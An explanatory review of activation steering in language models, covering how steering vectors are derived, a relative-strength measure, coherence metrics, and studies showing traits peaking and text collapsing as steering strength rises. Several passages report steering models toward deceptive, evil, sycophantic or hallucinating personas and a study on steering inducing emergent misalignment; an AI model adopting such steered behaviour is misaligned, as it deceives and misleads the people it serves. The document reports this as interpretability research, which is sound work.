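# Where activation steering breaks down at large intervention magnitudes

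## How activation steering works and how its strength is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the values set during training, stay the same. The researcher chooses a point partway through the computation and adds a vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait such as cheerfulness or readiness to refuse. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When they added the difference while the model was continuing a sentence that began with hatred, it wrote a declaration of love.

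Anyone steering a model has to choose the strength of the intervention, and very strong steering ruins the text. Describing where that happens requires some terminology and a unit of strength that carries over from one model to another.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Braun (2025) describes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the model first looks up a vector for each token, usually with thousands of entries. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. A final step then converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

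Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other block, a small neural network known as an MLP, processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that every token carries a running total up through the model:

h = (starting vector) + (everything the blocks have added so far)

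This total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h.

The model rescales the copy of the stream that each block receives. A common form of this normalisation divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then applies learned weights. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so the block receives (0.85, 1.13) before the learned weights are applied. An activation of (30, 40) gives the same result. The block receives the activation's direction but not its overall length, while the stream itself keeps that length. The effect of an added vector on the next block therefore depends on how large the vector is compared with the rest of the stream.

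### The steering equation

The basic operation is a single addition at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. A negative α pushes away from the trait.

The equation doesn't specify which tokens the vector is added to. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added it at every position after the prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added it at every position, including the prompt. The number of steered layers also varies. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers the first sixteen layers at once in one set of experiments.

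After v is added, it does not pass through the later layers unchanged. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. Every later block computes its output from the altered stream, and because normalisation and the MLP are non-linear, these outputs change in ways that no simple function of v describes. The attention blocks also draw on other tokens. The addition is exact at the layer where it is made, but only experiments can determine its effect beyond that layer.

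### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. The researcher collects texts that have the trait and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = (mean of h on texts with the trait) − (mean of h on texts without it)

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) give a concrete example in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, which describes an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's sea story. The artist on the team rated all 529 paragraphs of the book from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The team averaged the model's activations separately for the 74 calmest and 117 stormiest paragraphs, then subtracted the stormy average from the calm one to get a steering vector. Adding this vector makes the model's prose calmer, and subtracting it makes the prose stormier.

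Such a vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the calm paragraphs happened to be shorter or have more dialogue, v would include that difference too, and a larger α would amplify it along with the calm. Panickssery and colleagues limited this problem with matched pairs. They gave the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer, and averaged the differences in activations at that letter. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead filter the vector after computing it, keeping the directions along which the target trait varies more than the other traits in the dataset do.

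Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, can also produce v. The researcher starts from an arbitrary vector, adds it to the activations while the model processes example responses that show the trait, and computes the probability the model assigns to those responses. Gradient descent then adjusts v in small steps to raise that probability, while the model's weights stay frozen. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, write the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(next token | prompt and earlier tokens, with v added). A vector can be fitted to as little as one example, as in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* Unless the researcher fixes the length of v beforehand, this procedure sets both its length and its direction, so α = 1 is the natural strength for such a vector.

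A third source needs no examples of the trait at all. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one token. In symbols, with f₁, f₂ and so on for the amounts and d₁, d₂ and so on for the directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant, with nearly all the f's at zero

Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features for three models. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages where its value f is highest, so the name describes what activates the feature. Steering with the feature may not produce what the name describes.

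There are two ways to steer with a feature. One is to use its direction d as the steering vector and add αd. The other is clamping, which forces the feature's value to a chosen number k:

h ← h + (k − f)d

Suppose the feature has the value 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding ten units of d gives 12 and 10. Clamping to 10 gives 10 on both, which adds eight units to the first token and ten to the second. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition because the amount added does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone does not determine the final activation.

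### Relative strength

A coefficient of 5 can mean very different interventions in different papers, partly because the vectors differ in length. Some researchers scale v to length 1 before multiplying, while others keep its original length. Wu and colleagues use vectors of length 1 for most of their methods but calculate α from a steering factor and the highest value that the concept's direction reached on a set of test texts.

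Activations differ in length even more. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation length was about 1577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Adding five units of a length-1 vector therefore amounts to 14% of the activation's length in Llama and 0.3% in Qwen. Length also varies between layers of the same model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. Its steering strength scales with the activation's length, so the same coefficient pushes about two and a half times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22. Length can vary within a single layer too. In the Qwen model, it averaged about 840 for tokens the model generated and 1577 for prompt tokens.

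Relative strength removes most of this. It is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation that it joins:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (length of h)

If one team steers with α = 5, a vector of length 2 and activations of length 100, the push has length 10 and the relative strength is 0.1. Another team using the same α with a vector of length 8 and activations of length 20 would get a push of length 40 and a relative strength of 2, twenty times the first team's. Xenos and colleagues set the push as a fraction of the length of each token's activation, so that the relative strength is the same for long and short activations.

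The number determines how much weight h and v each keep in the input to the next block. If v is at right angles to h, as two unrelated directions roughly are in a space with thousands of dimensions, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the steered activation. Normalisation in effect divides both parts by that length, which gives their weights.

| Relative strength | Length of the steered activation (original = 1) | Weight of the original activation after rescaling | Weight of the steering vector after rescaling |
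|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

At low strength, the steering vector is a small addition to an otherwise intact activation. By a relative strength of 4, the next block receives mostly the steering vector and about a quarter of the original signal.

Relative strength is still an imperfect measure. It doesn't account for how many tokens and layers are steered, and it weights all directions equally, although a model may well be more sensitive to some than to others.

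### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why adding a fixed vector changes a trait, and why a larger multiple produces more of it, is the linear representation hypothesis, the view that concepts are directions in activation space. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that an earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that each feature is a single direction and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered linear behaviour the deeper idea and defined it by two claims, which Hewitt (2026) quotes and disputes in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

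Composition as addition is the claim that a model represents several features at once by summing their vectors. Intensity as scaling is the claim that the length of a feature's vector represents the feature's strength, or perhaps the model's confidence that the feature is present. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter for a text that only probably refers to Monday than for one that names the day.

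If intensity is scaling, doubling α should produce more of the same trait, turning mildly cheerful output into very cheerful output, and should never produce a different trait. If composition is addition, doubling α should leave the other terms in the sum unaffected, so a cheerful soup recipe should still be a soup recipe.

Neither claim sets an upper limit, so taken literally they don't allow for text becoming incoherent at high strength. When it does, either the hypothesis no longer holds at that distance or another part of the model is interfering. Normalisation is an obvious candidate, since in the table a doubling from 2 to 4 raises the steering vector's weight only from 0.89 to 0.97 but nearly halves what remains of the original. Braun's account of the hypothesis does allow for a model-dependent maximum, beyond which further movement changes the meaning very little. Braun also distinguishes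 a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which nearly all of them are. Steering a particular trait requires only the weak version, provided that the trait is one of those features.

Olah's definition also allows concepts that fill a curve or a surface. The days of the week might fill a curve, for example, if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Each point on such a curve has its own ray from zero, so the meaning changes from one ray to the next, while the distance along a ray sets the intensity.

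### Measuring coherence

Text is coherent if it is fluent, its sentences connect logically, and it makes sense as a reply to the prompt. Not all researchers define coherence this way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for instance, scores relevance to the question separately.

Most recent work uses another language model as a judge. Wei and colleagues ask it for a rating from 1 to 5, while *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses a scale from 0 to 100 and counts responses above 50 as coherent. Wu and colleagues collect separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, then take their harmonic mean. A single low score lowers this mean more than it would the ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0 have a harmonic mean of 0 but an ordinary average of 1.33. A judge can detect almost any kind of failure, but its scores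 depend on the model used and the wording of the prompt.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it needs no judge. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues scored the fluency of steered text this way, using probabilities from GPT-3. Perplexity can miss repetition, because a sentence repeated over and over soon becomes very predictable. It can also make a successful change of style look like damage, because the scoring model predicts the new style less well.

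Repetition counts measure looping directly. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) uses the share of repeated word sequences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen flag an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, if one word occurs six or more times in a row, or if one character occurs 21 or more times in a row. These rules miss text that repeats a phrase with small variations, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compute lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and compare it with that of unsteered text.

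Multiple-choice benchmarks test whether a model retains its knowledge under steering. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the correct letter. This measures knowledge more than coherence, because each answer is only one token long, and a model that picks the right letter may still become incoherent forty words into an essay.

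### Usable range, collapse and off-distribution activations

The usable range is the set of strengths at which the intended behaviour appears and the text is still coherent. Weaker steering has no noticeable effect, and stronger steering causes collapse, where the output becomes repetitive or garbled, or no longer depends on the prompt. For some traits the range may be empty, because the text becomes incoherent before the steering is strong enough to produce the behaviour.

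An off-distribution activation is one unlike any that the model produces on ordinary text. A popular explanation for collapse, which is defined by the model's output, is that steering makes its internal activations off-distribution. Training fitted the later layers to ordinary activations, so nothing guarantees that they produce sensible output from others. Testing this hypothesis requires a separate measure of how far off-distribution an activation is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen track the ratio of the steered activation's length to its original length and the cosine of the angle between the steered and original activations. Both are easy to compute but crude, because they don't determine where an activation lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, or whether ordinary text ever produces activations there.

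The usable range of steering strengths depends partly on the cut-off the researcher chooses. Xenos and colleagues accept a strength only if fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses a pass mark of 50 out of 100, which could easily give a wider range for the same outputs.

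## Turning features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet and in Llama models

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test of steering strength. The researchers picked 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, from a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature at a time, using nine steering factors between −20 and 20. At each factor, they estimated the model's accuracy on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from ten sampled answers per question. For every feature, accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range.

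### What the steering factor multiplies

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had extracted these features from the model's middle layer five months earlier. They measured steering strength in multiples of the highest value that a feature reached on the autoencoder's training text. If a feature peaked at 3, a factor of 5 corresponds to 15. So even the range in which MMLU accuracy held extends to five times the feature's maximum on that text. The autoencoder never gives a feature a negative value, so negative factors produce values that never occur naturally.

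Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, whereas the later study describes adding a constant. The difference is small in these units. A feature's value on the training text lies between 0 and 1, so clamping it to 5 adds between four and five units.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural maximum to get interesting results, and the strength needed varied by feature. They mostly used multiples of that maximum between −10 and 10. At around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. In their best-known example, they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic released a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, in May 2024 and shut it down after 24 hours, as Louapre (2025) recounts in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*.

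The factor of 10 in that example is twice the limit that Anthropic later found for MMLU accuracy. The bridge feature wasn't among the 29 features, so its limit may have been higher. A model may also be able to hold an entertaining conversation at a steering strength that would lower its MMLU accuracy.

The bridge feature's name may also fit only at very high values. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. Steering at ten times the maximum therefore reveals little about what the feature does at its usual levels.

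### Outside the range and inside it

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives sample answers at three strengths of a feature for awareness of gender bias. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered six completions, with both male and female nurses. At a factor of 5, it gave one completion, in which the nurse is "she", and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it greeted the reader and talked about the lack of men in elementary teaching, but never completed the sentence. Its English was still mostly sound, so in this example the answer became irrelevant before it stopped being fluent.

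Anthropic repeated the accuracy check with PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and found a similar range. Durmus describes the range as "mostly shared" across the 29 features, a slightly weaker result than for MMLU. Both tests measure knowledge, so their agreement mainly shows that the limit isn't specific to one set of questions.

Steering between −5 and 5 preserved accuracy, but it affected topics outside a feature's description. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, even though it is more closely related to immigration.

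Some of these off-target effects may have little to do with steering itself. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the training text, and Durmus found similar spillovers with ordinary prompts. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when prompted to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51% of the time when prompted to be generally against abortion.

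A few of the side effects were welcome. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories that Anthropic tested, though the neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. Another feature, for political neutrality, moved the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic took 50% to indicate neutrality, but a model choosing at random between two answers would also average 50%.

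### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and chose a feature in layer 15 of 32 that is active on mentions of the tower. The feature's highest recorded value was 4.77. Activations at that layer typically have a length of about 15, and the steering vector has length 1, so a coefficient of 15 would give a relative strength of about 1.

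The first trials used Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can steer open models with published features. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, however, steering had no obvious effect at 8 and produced a clear mention of the tower at 11, so neither coefficient worked for both prompts.

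Louapre then ran a sweep with 50 prompts at each strength and answers of up to 256 tokens. A judge model scored every answer for concept, instruction following and fluency on Wu and colleagues' scale. Below a coefficient of 5, steering had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, mentions of the tower increased while instruction following and fluency fell, with an abrupt change around 7 to 9. Beyond that, the tower disappeared from the answers, and the model wrote patterns unrelated to the prompt, such as a string of capital E's. In relative strength, the whole change from no effect to collapse happens between about a third and two thirds.

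The best coefficient was 8.5, a relative strength of 0.57. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the activation, the original activation still has a weight of 0.87 in the next block's input, but the fluency score fell to about 1.0, from just under 2 without steering. Dilution of the original signal can't explain a drop that large by itself. However, steering changes the activation at every token, so it affects every position that later layers attend to.

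A larger test at 8.5, with 400 new prompts and longer answers, gave average scores of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. On average, 27% of three-word sequences were repeats. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so the harmonic mean for a single answer is either 0 or at least 1. This implies that at least 56% of the answers scored 0 on one or more of the three measures. An unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response had an average harmonic mean of 1.67.

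Clamping the feature instead of adding to it produced more mentions of the tower without reducing fluency, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective in Gemma models. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also uses clamping, to make the model Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe prompts. Louapre then made the model's choice of words less random and penalised tokens it had already used, which reduced repetition and improved fluency. These two settings affect only how the program picks tokens, so some of the damage can be repaired without weakening the steering.

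Steering several features at once helped much less. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed unnaturally high values because they were raising one feature alone, when related features would normally be active alongside it. If so, steering several related features together should work better. Louapre tried eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers and got only a marginal improvement. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the features may have been duplicates and the search for the best values of the eight coefficients was very noisy.

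### A limit set by the features or by the layer

Anthropic called it surprising that all 29 features had the same range. One possible explanation is that each feature's maximum activation sets its natural scale, and the model tolerates about five times that maximum for any feature. Alternatively, the layer may tolerate steering vectors up to a certain length in almost any direction, and the 29 features may have had similar maximum activations.

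A feature with an unusually low maximum could help distinguish the two readings. If the limit depends on the feature, damage should still begin just past a factor of 5. If it depends on the layer, such a feature should be safe at much higher factors, because each unit of the factor changes the activations less. The published list of the 29 features gives descriptions but not maxima, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

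The Llama results favour measuring steering strength against the layer's typical activation length. Louapre calculated that steering at 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum, which had worked for Claude, would mean coefficients of roughly 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish. A feature's maximum is therefore a poor unit for comparing models. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was nearly a third of the layer's typical activation length, so a factor of 5 would have been a relative strength of about 1.6. If Claude's middle layer also tolerated a relative strength of about a half, a limit at factor 5 would mean that the maxima of the 29 features were around a tenth of the activation length. This is at least plausible for a model in which up to 300 features are active on a typical token.

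The symmetry of Anthropic's range also suggests that the limit depends on the length of the push. Accuracy fell at similar distances in both directions, even though a large positive value represents an extreme amount of the concept and a large negative value is one the autoencoder never produces. If the limit came from the meaning of the features, that similarity would be an odd coincidence.

These findings are less certain because the measurements were coarse. Nine factors spaced evenly from −20 to 20 would be five apart, so a feature that began to reduce accuracy at 6 would look the same as one that began at 9. Anthropic also acknowledged that the accuracy estimates were noisy. A good test would be to push the same layer's activations in random directions of matched length. If random directions reduced MMLU accuracy at the same point, the limit would be a property of the layer rather than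 of the individual features.

The strength at which steering starts to work varies. Templeton and colleagues needed different strengths for different features, and Louapre needed different strengths for different prompts with the same feature. So even when features share an upper limit, their usable ranges can differ, and a feature that takes effect only at high strengths may have hardly any usable range.

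### Auto Steer at its default strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire that chooses which features to steer and how strongly. Given a short request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples that do and don't fit the request, finds the features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature. Goodfire trained its autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

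Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 requests, ranging from "professional" to "misleading and ambiguous", and combined each with 171 MMLU questions, three from every subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer, which gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, text to rate from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour. The researchers compared Auto Steer with the question alone, with a prompt that stated the request, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together.

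| Model and measure | Plain question | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, MMLU accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, MMLU accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did in both models, but accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and by 13.5 in the larger. Making the same requests in a prompt didn't reduce accuracy, so the requests themselves didn't cause the drop. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because prompting barely changed the behaviour scores. Comparing the methods at strengths that produce equal amounts of the behaviour would be more informative.

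The averages combine very different results. Answers to MMLU questions tend to sound professional even without steering, and some requests left the 8B model close to its normal accuracy, such as "concise" at 61%. The unsteered answers had almost no humour, and Auto Steer increased it greatly, but accuracy fell to 32% and coherence to 1.4. With "educational", accuracy was 24.7%, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

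Some of the drop in accuracy comes from answers in the wrong format rather than from lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its final choice in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. A model that kept rambling after its reasoning and never marked a choice would be counted wrong even if it could have picked the right letter.

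The study also used only one strength per request, the tool's default, so it measures a single point on each request's curve and can't show where the usable range ends. The 70B model may have degraded less because larger models tolerate steering better, or because the default happened to be effectively weaker for it. Sprejer and colleagues allow for the second possibility and note that lower strengths might preserve accuracy while still changing the behaviour. Feature steering can also improve a benchmark score. *CorrSteer* (2025), which picks features whose activity correlates with task success, reports a 3.3% gain on MMLU.

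### What unchanged accuracy leaves out

A steep fall in MMLU accuracy is good evidence that steering has harmed a model, but steady accuracy is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic's own results are the clearest example. Steering between −5 and 5 raised age bias and shifted answers about immigration while accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA held steady, so checking only those two benchmarks would have missed both changes.

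Accuracy is also a rough guide to coherence. Across individual responses in the Auto Steer study, the correlation between the two was about 0.3 in both models, so differences in coherence account for only around 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in whether answers were right. Much of the rest comes from how hard the questions are. A single correct answer is therefore very weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning written above it. The link is far clearer in averages, with the least coherent responses right 30% to 35% of the time and the most coherent 70% to 90%.

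Coherence also fell further than accuracy. Auto Steer removed about two thirds of the 8B model's coherence above the minimum rating of 1, and about half of its accuracy above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The gap would probably be wider on a test where the model answered with only a letter, because it couldn't fall into loops like those in Louapre's outputs.

Anthropic listed its reliance on multiple-choice tests as a limitation and suggested having people compare steered models' answers across many kinds of task. Human readers would be more likely to notice the change in the nurse example at a factor of 5, where the model gave one completion and a comment about women in nursing instead of six varied completions.

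## Steering fifty behaviours: the trait peaks while coherence falls

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards fifty different behaviours and had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the written answers. As the steering coefficient rose, the target trait first became stronger and then faded, while coherence only fell. They revised the study in January 2026 and renamed it *What Can We Actually Steer?*

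The behaviours fall into five groups: personas such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, matters of style such as capital letters, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or neutral behaviour, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

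### The inverted U

The trait score rises at small steering coefficients, peaks at low to moderate ones and then declines. Coherence and relevance drop steeply as the steering gets stronger and approach zero at the largest coefficients.

Louapre's Eiffel Tower sweep showed the same pattern, with mentions of the tower increasing and then disappearing. One reason is that most traits need coherent sentences. A joke needs a set-up and a punchline, so the humour is lost once steering is strong enough to favour the same few tokens in every context. Style cues such as unusual punctuation can survive in broken text, which fits with the finding that the minority of behaviours that benefited from stronger steering were mostly style cues.

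The sweep has no coefficients between 0 and 1, so it doesn't test whether coherence holds steady under gentle steering. A coefficient of 1 is already substantial, because adding the unscaled difference-of-means vector moves a typical neutral activation to the trait's average. A coefficient of 20 overshoots that average by nineteen times the same distance.

### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a one-line prompt that told the model who or what to be. These are the average trait scores for four of the groups:

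| Group | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A convincing impersonation of Marie Curie has to talk about radium, and adding a vector at layer 15 apparently doesn't retrieve the relevant facts. They acknowledge that another layer might work better for public figures.

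The averages in the comparison don't fit the sweep very well. In the sweep, personas and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. But in the comparison, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. An average can't exceed the peak, so both results can be right only if personas peaked above 90.8 and the two averages cover different ranges of coefficients. The order of the groups is therefore uncertain, except that public figures did worst in both.

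Some of the success with misaligned behaviours may also come from damage to the model. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but a model that is losing coherence will make false statements anyway, and the judge could count these as hallucinations.

### What the average coherence of 49.3 covers

Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. They averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. If the steered averages include answers at coefficients far above the best one, these gaps are larger than careful steering would produce.

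The evidence is mixed on whether the scores cover the whole sweep of coefficients. Bas and Novak describe them as averages "across all trials", which suggests that they do. But personality traits scored 90.8, and a trait that faded early could hardly average that much over coefficients up to 20. If the coherence scores come from the same answers as the trait scores, they probably describe coefficients that worked well for the trait.

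Even then, 49.3 is probably too pessimistic. Coherence falls throughout the sweep, so a smaller coefficient could give more coherent text with slightly less of the trait. A fair comparison with prompting needs the coherence at each behaviour's best coefficient, which the study doesn't report.

### Vector separation and the number of examples

Bas and Novak tested whether the separation between examples with a trait and those without it predicts how well a behaviour responds to steering. Across the fifty behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the average trait score of the steered answers was −0.045. With a sample of fifty, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

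It is also unclear what they correlated, because they describe separation first as a difference in activations and later as a difference in trait scores between the example texts. The regression slope of −0.055 suggests they used the difference in trait scores. With a correlation of −0.045, that slope means the two correlated quantities vary by similar amounts, and trait scores probably vary by at least ten points from one behaviour to another. Differences between average activations could hardly vary that much, since Louapre found that a whole activation at layer 15 of the instruction-tuned version of this model has a length of only about 15. The null result may therefore apply to how strongly the example texts display a trait, and leave open whether the length of the vector predicts anything.

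When the steering direction was computed from few examples, the trait peaked at a low coefficient, but with more examples it kept growing as the coefficient rose, and the collapse came later. Bas and Novak suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it. They plot this result for only one behaviour, the vegan persona, at coefficients from 1 to 10.

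Part of the shift arises because the coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the number of examples. Suppose the true difference between the two sets has a length of 3, and chance differences among 10 examples add a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The vector then has a length of 5. With 100 examples, the noise shrinks by a factor of √10 to about 1.3, and the vector's length falls to about 3.3. A coefficient of 2 then adds as much of the trait as before, but the total push is about a third shorter. Removing the noise is a real improvement, but the shift would look smaller if plotted against relative strength instead of the coefficient.

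### Amplifying and suppressing a persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically defeatist) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For all six personas in both models, adding the vector ruined the text at smaller coefficients, and more abruptly, than subtracting it did.

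Their explanation is that ordinary text contains few extreme personas, so adding the vector soon produces off-distribution activations. Subtracting it moves the model towards the neutral prose it routinely writes, at least until the suppression becomes excessive.

The limit here must depend on the direction of the push as well as its length, because a vector has the same length whether the researcher adds or subtracts it. This complicates the idea, supported by Anthropic's symmetrical range, that length alone sets the limit. Anthropic may have missed a difference between the two directions because it measured MMLU accuracy at widely spaced strengths.

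Izawa and colleagues also give scores for sample answers from Qwen at increasing coefficients. The system prompt already included an instruction to adopt the persona, so the trait scores are fairly high even without steering.

| Coefficient | Humour: trait | Humour: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
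| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

Humour peaks at a coefficient of 1, but this is a poor setting because it gains 3 points of humour and loses 33 points of coherence. The defeatist persona's score starts lower, with more room to rise, and is still rising at 2.5. The trait score also falls more slowly than the quality of the text. At 2.5, the humour-steered answer to a question about recycling consists largely of the word "like", yet the judge still rates its humour at 55.9.

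### Scores that miss the collapse

Standard benchmarks showed little of this. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. This may be because Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, which gave the vector little chance to affect the answer if the model replied with a single letter. Accuracy fell much further in the Auto Steer study, where the models reasoned in writing before answering.

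Perplexity also tracked coherence poorly in Qwen, rising by similar amounts in both steering directions although coherence fell much faster in one of them. It tracked coherence more closely in Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, declined modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed.

The coherence score depends on a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, so Izawa and colleagues compared its judgments with those of humans. Three people each compared 60 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge about which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. The test was easy because each pair combined an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. It supports using the judge to detect collapse, but gives little evidence of how well the judge detects small differences.

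### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that much of the damage comes from steering the residual stream. The stream also carries facts, places and dates, so a vector taken from it contains much besides the persona. They looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention block and each contribute part of its output.

They first computed a persona vector at the input and output of every block. Its direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. They then measured how much each head in that block contributed to the persona vector. The same three heads contributed most for every persona except hallucination in Qwen, which depended on three heads in layer 19.

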